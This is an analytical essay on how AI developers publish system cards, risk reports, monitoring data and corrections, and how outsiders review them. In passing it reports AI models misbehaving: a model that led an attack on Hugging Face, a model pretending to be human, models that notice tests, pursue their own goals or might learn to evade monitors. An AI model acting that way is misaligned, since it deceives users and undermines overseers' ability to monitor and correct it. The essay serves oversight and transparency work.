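Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, looks beyond the model's behaviour to its effects on society. In its report, Pratt and Tanjaya recommend four practices:

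- sharing information about use, for example by country, sector and purpose;
- supporting research on effects such as changes in jobs, energy use and the spread of synthetic media;
- reporting incidents and violations of the developer's policies;
- publishing summaries of users' feedback and explaining how the developer responds to it.

The review found that companies were collecting some of this information but generally not sharing it. Most providers let users send feedback, for instance, but typically published no summaries of it. Outsiders did much of the reporting through surveys, journalism and public collections of conversations. The review uses data from around January 2025, so it doesn't reflect disclosures made in 2026.

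Pratt and Tanjaya also explain why it is unclear who should report. An app's maker often knows how people use it, while the developer of the underlying model may see only part of that use. Each can argue that the other should report. Pratt and Tanjaya suggest that app makers collect the information and model developers combine and publish it. This division is sensible when the two have a contract, because the contract can require the app maker to share totals without sharing conversations.

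In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) propose a larger role for governments in connecting information about how companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and effects follow. A developer would struggle to make these connections alone. For example, banks might report a wave of unusually convincing fraud while the developer sees many requests for persuasive letters and an app maker sees a sudden increase in new accounts. Each observation could be innocent, and only somebody with all three would have good reason to suspect a link.

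The proposals work best together. Chan's reports would be the easiest to start because a developer can produce them from its own data. They can't show whether a model that follows its spec perfectly still causes people to lose their jobs or money. The broader proposals address that question, but they require agreement among many organizations, and even then it may be impossible to attribute an effect to one model.

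### Obstacles

The estimates above depend on people reading some conversations, but privacy limits who may read them. Developers can reduce the intrusion by removing names, having software do the first review, and publishing only totals large enough to hide individuals. They can also restrict human review to conversations from users who have agreed to it. This may bias the results, since people who discuss sensitive subjects are probably less likely to agree. Developers should report what share of conversations was eligible for review, so readers can judge how serious this bias might be.

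This problem is harder when customers forbid the developer to store their conversations. A monitor can still check each conversation as it happens and count the ones it flags without keeping any text. The developer can then publish the count, but its reviewers can't check whether the flags were correct. Applying the error rate from other customers is risky because a hospital or a bank uses a model differently from the public. One solution is to let these customers review their own alerts and report only how many they confirmed. OpenAI already sends alerts to businesses that want them, so this would require little new technology, though customers would need a reason to do the work.

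**Open weights** prevent developers from monitoring use directly, because people can run the models on their own computers. Pratt and Tanjaya found little evidence that anyone was tracking the use of open models. Developers can learn something from surveys, public incident databases and companies that host the model for others. They should not present figures from their own hosted service as representative of all use, because people with harmful plans have good reason to choose a private copy. The most useful statement in a card may be that the developer can't measure how people use downloaded copies.

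Embarrassment discourages disclosure even where measurement is easy. A developer that looks harder for failures will find more of them, and may then seem worse than a competitor that didn't look. Rodriguez and colleagues identify fear of criticism and legal liability as a major obstacle in child safety. Their response to OpenAI's classifier suggests one remedy. They gave the company credit for publishing an unflattering result and directed some of their criticism at companies that published nothing. However, praise from experts may not outweigh the risk of a lawsuit. Pratt and Tanjaya suggest that policymakers consider mandatory reporting where companies' incentives conflict with the public interest. A common requirement would remove most of the competitive disadvantage if it also set common definitions.

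Attackers could study a report to learn how to avoid the monitor. Chan warns that even a list of the measures a developer tracks might help them. A commenter on *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a LessWrong discussion of OpenAI's internal system, worried that future models might also learn from such publications, but thought that a sufficiently capable model would assume it was being watched anyway. As with the release-day card, a developer should give exact thresholds, the wording of a classifier's instructions and unrepaired gaps only to a regulator or a trusted outside tester. Publishing the prevalence of deception over the past three months would help an attacker very little. Developers can also report a safeguard failure after fixing it, as long as they give the date they discovered it.

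## Deciding what must be ready at release and what can follow

Testing a model and explaining the results takes weeks, but most developers want to launch as soon as the model is ready. Delaying the launch until the system card is complete puts a company's safety staff under heavy pressure to finish, but a company that launches first may publish the rest of the card late or not at all.

### How much time testers get

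In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with o3 before its planned launch. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automation speeds up tests with fixed questions, but it helps less when somebody has to work out why a model keeps failing and whether a better tool would fix the problem.

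Some cards also came late that year. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google considered the first version experimental, though the public could already use it. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its card about six weeks later. OpenAI never published a card for GPT-4.1, which it did not regard as a frontier model.

The better-known problems of 2026 involved unfinished work rather than missing cards. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and the UK AI Security Institute could not complete one of its sets of tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before establishing whether there was a real increase in how often the model gave overconfident answers and pretended to be human, as there appeared to be. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called the model's card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's and doubted that its tests would have detected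 a new alignment problem.

Outside testers also have to divide their time among competing launches. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) lists new models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released in one week around the start of September. A group with a few specialists can't examine four companies' models in depth at once.

Anthropic's experience suggests that even a deadline with no launch attached can be too tight. Its first policy called for a full round of tests every three months. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round three days late, saying the extra days had let its teams improve their elicitation. Some tests had still lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months. According to the policy's changelog, the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize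 frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. A longer interval is also more convenient for the company, but the explanation is believable, since the schedule had little slack if three days made a noticeable difference.

### The case against tying everything to the launch

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, argues against making more safety documents a condition of release, because launches are already complicated and companies are in a great hurry. If a missing section blocks the launch, managers will want it finished on time even if the quality suffers. Safety researchers then have to produce it in a short burst, an inefficient use of their time.

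He also thinks that most of the danger probably comes from models that companies use internally. By release day, employees may have worked with a model for months, and a thief could already have stolen it. A report published just before launch comes too late for those risks, and may even encourage employees to treat a model as harmless until outsiders can use it. A company that reports only on releases also has no natural occasion to report on a model it keeps to itself, and such a report matters most when that model is far more capable than the public ones.

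METR made a similar case about testing in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025. It argued that a powerful AI model can endanger the public before its release, because criminals may steal it, employees may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals of its own during training or internal use. METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to forecast them even earlier. It still considers testing before release probably necessary, because outsiders can misuse a public model. METR's argument is about when to test and Greenblatt's is about when to publish, so a developer could follow both by testing early and publishing on a fixed schedule.

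Events in 2026 support the point about internal risk. OpenAI never meant to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic also had incidents during testing. In a letter to the company, Rep. Casar's office noted that, by Anthropic's account, the earliest happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Between the April incident and the review, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with a thorough, 319-page card that couldn't report the incident because nobody at the company had noticed it.

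Greenblatt would prefer a report every quarter. His second choice is to require the information within a fixed period after each release, such as a month. The quarterly report would also cover any internal model that was clearly more capable than the public ones and had been in use for longer than a set time. Companies could delay this disclosure by a few months to avoid revealing a future product, and the rule could apply only above a certain level of capability. He does not want to require a report before every internal deployment. That would make the rush worse, and companies would resist publishing information about unreleased models.

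Under either of Greenblatt's schedules, a company may deploy a model before reporting on it, so the public has to rely on results from an earlier model. He accepts this as long as progress is fairly slow and steady and the safeguards have some margin, meaning they are strong enough for any model the company has a reasonable chance of training within the next several months, ideally six.

A fixed reporting schedule can stop working when AI progress speeds up. Suppose a company's safeguards would suffice for six months of progress at the current pace. It reports every three months, and its information is a month old when it publishes. Outsiders are then at most four months behind, which leaves a two-month margin. If progress doubles in speed, the safeguards would suffice for only three months, and the company could outgrow them a month before outsiders read about it.

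Greenblatt acknowledges this weakness and wants more frequent reports if AI begins to automate AI research or a new method speeds it up. METR estimates that AI has nearly doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, which suggests that more frequent reports may already be necessary, although faster research doesn't lead to equally faster progress. Greenblatt also concedes that a reporting process separate from releases may be too hard to establish. In that case, he thinks adding requirements to the launch would not necessarily be a mistake.

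Demanding release conditions could also give companies an unwanted incentive to keep their best models to themselves, if they must publish a great deal before selling a model but little before using it internally.

Holden Karnofsky, who according to GovAI led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, has a related objection to rigid commitments in general. He thinks a strict rule helps if its authors predicted the future correctly. If they didn't, staff may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose, or spend time on it that they should spend on a greater danger. He also worries about honesty. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, and he felt enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He doesn't believe the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. But a card's writers would feel the same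 pressure if one bad result could stop a launch that hundreds of people were waiting for.

Karnofsky works for a company that benefits from being able to launch when it likes, so readers should be a little wary of his conclusion. His description of the pressure is more persuasive because it doesn't make his employer look good.

### The case for holding the launch

Karnofsky also gives some of the best evidence for the other side. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without a policy that required it. The work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and they cooperated because the goal was public and had the leadership's support. A system card also needs help from teams with other priorities. The product team has a strong reason to answer the testers' questions before a launch, but a month later it is probably busy with the next model.

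Karnofsky concludes that a goal should be ambitious but achievable. By that standard, a short list of release-day requirements that a team can complete properly is better than a long list that it will rush.

Without a deadline, developers can publish system cards late or not at all, as happened in 2025. If cards had been due within 30 days of release, Google would have been on time with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI would have been almost two weeks late with Grok 4. But if the rule had exempted models that their developers didn't consider frontier models, it would not have applied to GPT-4.1. A grace period therefore needs a definition of which models it covers, and someone other than the developer should write that definition.

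A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise. When Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, it dropped language implying that it would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptably low. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that this broke promises that many people had based important decisions on. GovAI was less troubled, partly because it had already doubted that Anthropic would pause and because the old policy contained an escape clause.

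Some promised follow-ups do appear. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But readers had to trust the company to do so, because it had already released the model and a delay would have harmed only its reputation.

Officials may also need the evidence before the public gets the model. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners because the US government had asked it to delay the full launch, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. An executive order that month had created a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The Commerce Department approved a broad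 launch after more testing, according to an Axios account cited in *OpenAI to release new frontier AI model* (Nair, 2026). The public launch came about two weeks after the delay was announced.

OpenAI did not want this level of government oversight to become permanent. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive testing but disliked the idea of officials choosing the company's customers. The episode suggests that a large developer can tolerate a two-week delay, which is far more time than Apollo had with Astra. A company would find it harder to accept such a delay alone while its competitors launched.

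A company can restrict a model on its own servers if a later test goes badly, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Before releasing an open-weight model, it therefore has to finish any test that might reveal a serious danger, even if that takes months.

Quarterly reports can also lag behind model releases. In the four months after its August risk report, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, then Sonnet 5.5, and then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. A business that relied only on quarterly reports could adopt a model and replace it without reading any safety results for that model.

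Greenblatt is right that a launch is a bad time to write long explanations, and that reports on internal models shouldn't be tied to releases. But a test run after release can't influence the decision to release, so a developer should finish the decisive tests before launch, even if it publishes the full account later.

### Small developers

Investors and trade groups often object that safety paperwork favours large companies, which can hire people to do it. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that made this argument about California's law, invests in many AI companies and would profit if they faced fewer rules. Large developers can also benefit from this argument, since sympathy for small companies may lead legislators to relax the rules for everyone.

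The complaint still has some merit. Suppose writing a card takes one person four weeks and a company releases four models a year. That is almost 2% of total working time at a company of 20 people, and less than 0.04% at a company of 1,000. The tests themselves probably cost more than writing the card. In a small company, the people who would write the card may also be the ones fixing the last problems with the product, so a rule that blocks the launch until the card is ready hurts the company more than a rule that sets a later deadline for the card.

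But few small companies build the models that cause the most concern. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations probably costs tens of millions of dollars, and most of the duties in the American laws apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Anthropic, which is well above that threshold, recommends that regulators avoid creating unnecessary work for smaller developers when deciding who must analyse risks. It also suggests that one analysis could cover a broad group of similar models.

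A small company that adapts another developer's model could link to the original card and report only what it changed. It would still need to run new tests if it removed safeguards or trained the model on dangerous material, because the danger to the public doesn't depend on the developer's size.

### Anthropic's timetable

Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic still publishes system cards with new models but publishes risk reports on a separate, fixed schedule.

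| Event | What Anthropic publishes | When |
|---|---|---|
| It releases a model | A system card | In practice, at release |
| Three to six months pass | A risk report on all public models and the riskiest internal ones | With information no more than 30 days old |
| It releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has analysed in public | An analysis of that model's risks | At release |
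| It decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed in public | An analysis of that model's risks | Within 30 days of the decision |

The policy calls the separate analyses in the last two rows off-cycle updates. Because of them, analysis of the most important models doesn't have to wait for the next risk report. In each risk report, Anthropic must also consider whether its decisions since the previous report to use riskier models internally still seem reasonable.

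Anthropic still requires a risk analysis by the time it releases a public model that is a big step forward. A system card can serve as that analysis if it explains how the new model changes the company's earlier conclusions. Cards for leading models therefore still need an argument about risk, and can't just refer readers to the next report.

The 30-day rule for internal models is harder to check from outside because the period begins when Anthropic decides that a model poses significantly greater risks, not when staff start using it. If the company takes two months to decide, it can publish three months after the first use and still comply. Including both dates in each analysis would help.

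Anthropic has met the main deadline so far, publishing its first risk report in February 2026 and its second on 14 August, a little under six months later. The August report covers the period up to 15 July, 30 days before publication. That is the full allowance, which Anthropic had introduced only five weeks earlier to avoid having to include very recent changes at short notice.

The August report also justified the separate timetable. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of such reports, but he changed his mind in *Anthropic Risk Report* because Anthropic had revealed much that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. He found almost all of the 186 pages meaningfully new. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on how the company reviews models before internal use, a subject that a card about a public product could easily leave out.

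The report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that Anthropic does not plan to release. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. If disclosures were tied only to releases, Anthropic would have had no occasion to publish this. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

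Fixed dates don't guarantee that a company finds its problems in time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's safeguards that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The February risk report came out during that gap, and Anthropic had to revise that report's conclusions in August, though the second report at least gave the company an obvious place to do so.

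Six months is also a long time at the current pace of AI development. Mowshowitz said that a one-month-old coverage date, which would have seemed fine a year earlier, now seemed quite old. Claude Opus 5 came out after that date, so the August report didn't have to cover it. An internal model that Anthropic began using on 16 July might not appear in a risk report until 14 February 2027, unless it triggered the 30-day rule. That seven-month gap is much longer than Greenblatt's quarterly schedule would allow.

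GovAI welcomes the reports, particularly their coverage of internal models, but notes that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Outsiders have begun to examine the results. In October, for example, METR published the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

The new reports have not replaced Anthropic's system cards. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed a card even for Sonnet 5.5, a faster and cheaper model than Opus 5.5. The evidence that the cards are getting shorter is weak. The card for version 5.1, published just after the August report, is shorter than the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but version 5.1 was also a smaller update. Anyone who wants the whole argument now has to read both the card and a 186-page risk report.

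Other large developers could copy the arrangement with moderate effort. GovAI notes that a risk report covers broadly what companies are already expected to give the authorities in confidence under California's rules and the EU code. Much of the work would be deciding what to remove from the public version.

### A schedule for one release

The table sorts the work on Heron 3, an invented model, by whether the results could change the release decision. The launch is on 15 December 2026, so the 30-day deadline falls on 14 January 2027, and the first quarterly report is due on 15 March.

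| Item | Deadline | Could the answer change the release decision? |
|---|---|---|
| The version on sale, and how it differs from the tested ones | Before release | Yes. If they differ greatly, the tests may not apply. |
| Tests near a capability threshold, with the elicitation settings | Before release | Yes. A model above the threshold needs stronger safeguards. |
| Attacks on the safeguards, and known gaps | Before release | Yes. The developer has to fix a serious weakness first. |
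| Signs that the model deceives users or oversteps its instructions | Before release | Yes. The developer should treat an unexplained increase as real until it knows better. |
| Forecast of behaviour in real use | Before release | Yes, if it predicts serious failures. |
| Remaining risk, and a list of unfinished work | Before release | Yes. The people who decide must know what nobody has tested. |
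| Full prompts, examples and statistical details | 30 days | No, if the card already gives the main results and settings. |
| Scores on harmless abilities, such as translation | 30 days | No, though some customers may wait for them. |
| Outside testers' full reports | 30 days | No, if the developer had their main findings before the launch. |
| Rates of misbehaviour, misuse and false blocks | Quarterly | No, because the data don't exist yet. They may justify restricting the model later. |
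| Overall risk from all models, including internal ones | Quarterly | Rarely for a single release. It may change how the company uses models internally. |
| Long studies, such as a trial in a real laboratory | Quarterly updates until finished | Yes, but they take too long. The developer should apply the stronger safeguards until it has the result. |

Staff who want to launch could abuse this test by claiming that an inconvenient item wouldn't change the decision. To make that harder, before starting work on an item, the testing team should write down which result would delay the release. If it can name one, the item should be finished before launch; otherwise it can usually wait.

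The developer must meet the legal deadlines in any case. It must also publish its forecast before seeing the real results, because readers could not trust it otherwise.

Customers sometimes need information that wouldn't change the developer's decision to release a model. A hospital may commit to a model because of its health scores, even though poor scores would not have stopped a general release. The developer can either publish such results before the launch or warn customers that they are still to come. A wrong score is worse than a missing one, so a developer that hasn't had time to check an unexpected result should hold it back and explain why.

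The schedule should be stricter in two cases. If people will be able to download the weights, the developer can't add safeguards to their copies later, so it should either finish the long studies first or not release the weights. If an internal model is far ahead of Heron 3, the developer should test it before widespread use and publish an analysis within 30 days after that use begins, without waiting for the quarterly report.

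Finally, the developer needs a reason to meet the later dates once the launch is over. It could make its next release depend on meeting them. Staff would then feel some of the pressure of a release deadline, but they would have had at least a month to do the follow-up work calmly. With new models coming every couple of months, a missed date would delay the next release soon enough to matter. The card for Heron 3 could make this commitment in three sentences: "We will publish the full test details and the outside testers' reports by 14 January 2027. Our first quarterly report will follow by 15 March. If we miss either date, we will not release another model until we have caught up."

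## Correcting a card and having outsiders check it

Errors in a system card can come to light between scheduled follow-up reports, and the product keeps changing after the card is published. Readers therefore need a *change log*, a dated list of edits, to check whether a number they relied on still holds.

### What a change log should record

The log at the top of the Astra card has six entries, all from September 2026. Some only give explanations, such as the 9 September entry on how the alignment tests relate to training. On the same day, OpenAI rewrote the section on metagaming and removed a chart from it "to reduce confusion". Later entries extend the card to GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and dots.

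The most important entry for a hospital is OpenAI's revision of Astra's HealthBench scores, made because a test was misconfigured. The entry omits the old scores, which setting was wrong, and whether the mistake affected other tests. A hospital that chose Astra in its first nineteen days can't tell from the entry whether the true scores are better or worse than the ones it saw.

A good correction needs only a few sentences. For example, the developer of a fictional model called Heron 3 could write: "5 January: Heron 3 scored 71% on medical questions, not 78%. We had left a search tool on by mistake. We reran the four other tests with the same setup, and no score changed by more than a point."

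Anthropic (2026) was more specific in the log of its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which gives section numbers for most of the edits of 11 June. One edit corrected the reasoning effort at which Fable 5 had done best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, from maximum to high. A customer who copied the wrong setting would have paid for extra thinking and perhaps got worse results. Anthropic also replaced "Mythos" with "Fable" on figures in three sections, which matters because the two versions have different safeguards. It was vaguer about "a minor error" in its description of another figure, and readers can't judge whether an error is minor unless they know what it was.

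The log also records a change to the product itself. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that restrict work on building frontier language models. It then changed them so that an older Opus model takes over when they are triggered, and updated the card to match. It kept the original description in the model welfare section, because the findings there are about the first version.

| Change | What to record | New tests |
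|---|---|---|
| Wrong label or wording | The old and new text, and where it is | None |
| Wrong score | Both scores, the cause, and any conclusion that relied on the old one | The affected test, and others with the same setup |
| Clearer explanation | What readers could have misunderstood | None |
| New version of a test or grader | What changed, and when | At least one older model on the new version |
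| Changed safeguard | What it did before and does now, and the date customers got it | Dangerous requests it misses and harmless ones it blocks |
| Added model or product | Which old results still apply, and why | Whatever the old results don't cover |

Anthropic wrote in the Fable 5 card that it had prioritized the robustness and coverage of its classifiers to launch sooner, and would make them more precise later. Each such change to the safeguards needs its own entry, even if customers notice only fewer false blocks.

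Developers could decide in advance which changes will make their results out of date. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for reporting the context of AI tests, calls these conditions *obsolescence criteria*. Its examples are substantial fine-tuning, a changed component and a new context of use. None of the 20 reports the researchers examined included such criteria. A developer that has published its criteria will find it harder to claim later that an inconvenient change was too small to matter.

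### How silent changes break comparisons

A small change in a test can hide progress or create a false appearance of it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on its model o3. On a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format that required finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

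OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards. If OpenAI had instead used the harder format for o1 and the easier one for o3 without saying so, readers would have seen a jump from 35% to 59%. The real difference between the models was nine points in one format and zero in the other.

A new grader can mislead in the same way. If a model scored 90% at launch and its successor scores 88% under a stricter grader, the successor looks worse. But if the old model would score only 84% under the stricter grader, the successor is better. OpenAI's general warning against comparing cards protects readers from this mistake, but readers can only make the comparison if the old model is rerun. When OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests on 22 September, it added Astra's results on the new versions, so readers can connect the old scores with the new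 ones.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic generally took other developers' scores from their own publications or from public leaderboards, and ran only some of the tests itself. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that collects public test results and flags missing information. The researchers examined 181 cases in which several organizations had reported the same measurement, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold the researchers had set.

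### How outsiders check a card

Outsiders can test the model, review the developer's reasoning or score the card against a checklist. Some of these checks require much more from the developer than others.

| Check | Access | Time | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | The released configuration, and a version without safeguards | Ideally several weeks before release | A separate report, from which the developer can remove secrets but not bad results |
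| Reviewing the reasoning | The unredacted argument, the data behind it, and staff who answer questions | About a month | The right to disagree and to criticize redactions |
| Scoring the card | The public card | Days | No permission needed, though the developer should have a chance to reply |

SecureBio, which tested Astra's biology safeguards, publishes its working terms. It chooses its own methods and writes its own report. The developer sees the report first and can point out confidential business information, but cannot remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also keeps some questions entirely private and compares a model's score on those with its score on the rest, which could reveal that the model saw the other questions in training. Some companies pay SecureBio's costs, never on condition of a particular result, and it discloses these payments.

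These terms work only if the developer agrees to them. Staufer and colleagues interviewed experts who pointed out that developers grant access to private models voluntarily, so a tester may hesitate to offend the company. Several also described a conflict between careful testing and the pressure to launch, and wanted standard timeframes. Until those exist, each tester should at least report how much time it had.

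The card should also explain what the outside test was for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, distinguishes between confirming a developer's claim, checking it with an independent method, and supplying expertise that the developer lacks. For example, a virologist who helps write a test supplies expertise without confirming the developer's conclusion.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets detailed terms for reviewing the company's reasoning in risk reports, and these terms would suit system cards too. Reviewers must understand how tests can mislead. Their organization must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its income can't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. They receive the report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can't reveal confidential information but are otherwise free to criticize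 the report, the redactions and the company's conduct. If a card's reviewers had 30 days, their comments would often appear after the launch and could influence only the next launch.

The policy requires such a review only if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information an outsider would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can also request one. The trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, and Mowshowitz thought it should at least do so next time. Anthropic has since disclosed that it met the threshold, so its next report may require a review if its leaders or the trust judge the redactions significant.

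Reviews that Anthropic arranged earlier in the year show why this work is valuable. METR (2026) examined the company's argument in February that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. The report changed after METR had received it. METR published an original and an updated review, and recommends the original. For Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also reviewed the versions of 11 February and 3 March separately and listed the differences between its two reviews. Without the version dates, a reader could easily apply METR's conclusions to text it never reviewed.

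METR's access has grown since then. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, office space and access similar to that of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. The access should help them find things a company might not think to show a visitor, but sharing an office for months may also make people reluctant to embarrass one another. METR takes no payment for its reviews, but AI companies give it free use of their models, which it also needs for its own research.

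Good access doesn't help the public much if the reviewer can't share the evidence. In a separate project, METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report and found that the public one understated how much AI development was speeding up. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). One of Anthropic's founders acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help others develop AI faster.

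The four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) could also decide which private evidence METR disclosed, though METR notes that they had no editorial control. A company could therefore approve only the reassuring evidence. Reviewers can make such selection less misleading by stating whether the withheld evidence would weaken or strengthen their conclusion.

### What scoring studies have found

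Scoring a card takes the least cooperation, so researchers have done it most often. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who all helped write the STREAM standard, applied the standard to reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts scored the report independently, and all three settled disagreements together. They then invited the companies to object.

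On its best-described test, the o3 report met at least the minimum for 11 of 20 applicable criteria. On theirs, the Opus 4 report did so for 11 of 23 and the Gemini report for 5 of 19. Many gaps would be easy to close, since 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by one or more of the reports. None of the three gave a sample question, the full elicitation procedure or a specific result that would have disproved its conclusion.

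Outsiders can sometimes add a comparison that a card lacks. Google's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with Google's older models, so it showed that the model was improving but not whether it had reached the level of an expert. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts and found that Gemini was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three.

*Audit Cards* covers a wider range of reports, including some by outside testers. Staufer and colleagues scored the 20 reports from 0 to 2 on each of nine items, and the average was 0.86. The reports did fairly well at describing what the testers had examined (1.25) and how (1.15), but badly on the testers' access and resources (0.35) and on how the developer had chosen and paid them (0.15). Outside testers' reports did not always score higher than developers' own. Among reports on OpenAI's o1, AISI's scored 1.25, OpenAI's own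 card 0.89 and METR's 0.78. Like STREAM, these scores measure only how fully a report describes the work.

*Evaluation Cards*, published in June 2026, is by far the largest study. Its software processed about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the limit on the length of an answer. In the 180 combinations of model and test where both the developer and an outsider had reported results, outsiders gave 16.6% of these settings on average and developers gave none. In 98.2% of all combinations, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually have no second result to compare it with.

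Reuel and colleagues also found that the median test had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. This figure probably overstates how much is missing, because their system had matched detailed descriptions to only 211 of the 635 tests. Language models that score documentation can make similar mistakes. *AI Transparency Atlas* has three language models label each item as detailed, mentioned or absent, and uses the majority label. This is cheap enough to repeat for every release, but all three models will mark an item as absent if the search misses the right page.

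Two broader indexes grade companies instead of single cards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100. IBM got 95, xAI and Midjourney got 14 each, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advises caution about the fall because the 2025 edition used new criteria and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. The index also sets a good example by disclosing a potential conflict of interest. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, and the paper states that the scores were final by then and that a colleague had reviewed his contributions.

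Seven experts graded nine companies on safety for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, which included information sharing as one of six categories. Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company got an A in any category, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*.

### Why disclosure attracts criticism

Developers that publish the most also give critics the most to criticize. Reed and colleagues chose their three reports partly because they were among the most detailed. Some other companies were left out because they had published no report on their main model, or too little to compare with STREAM. METR could fault Anthropic's reasoning in February because Anthropic had written it down and shared it. A manager may conclude that a short card, or no card, is safer for the company's reputation.

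Customers can put some pressure on companies to be more transparent. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies that sell mainly to other businesses are considerably more transparent, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that transparency depends mostly on each company's own priorities, not on industry-wide incentives.

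One proposed remedy is for critics to also name what a developer's competitors have not disclosed. For example, someone who complains that Heron 3's developer stopped testing while scores were still rising would also name the competitors that don't publish their test budgets at all. The experts who responded to OpenAI's child-safety classifier did something similar.

Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* applied this kind of pressure in December 2025, when DeepSeek released its V3.2 model with a card that mentioned no safety tests. The article called skipping them extremely irresponsible, but acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing the results. The main weakness of this remedy is that a critic can fairly blame a company for its silence but can't infer from it how dangerous the model is.

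Companies that disclose little may also not care about criticism. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, and Mistral responded to its last-place ranking by saying the index didn't suit its approach. A company with a mediocre card may use its rivals' silence as an excuse. Critics can reduce that risk by scoring every company against the same list and giving no points for a missing answer. For the worst offenders, a legal minimum for disclosure is probably more effective than embarrassment.

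### Ten questions for any card

Readers without special access can still learn a lot by asking the same questions of every card. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the Astra card.

| Question | The Astra card |
|---|---|
| Which version and safeguards produced each result? | Mostly clear. OpenAI ran its main safety tests without the outer safeguards, but scores for older models may come from later versions. |
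| What result would have changed the conclusion? | Partly answered. There are warning lines for biology, but no stated limit for the decline in monitorability. |
| Could more effort have raised the score? | Yes. OpenAI calls its capability results a lower bound. |
| Do the scores show how often something happens in real use? | Mostly not, and OpenAI warns readers of this. Its simulation covers only its employees' coding tasks. |
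| Did the model suspect a test? | Often. OpenAI gives rates and checks whether they explain the improvement in one simulation. |
| What do the safeguards miss? | Well answered. The card gives failure rates and names an interface without misalignment monitoring. |
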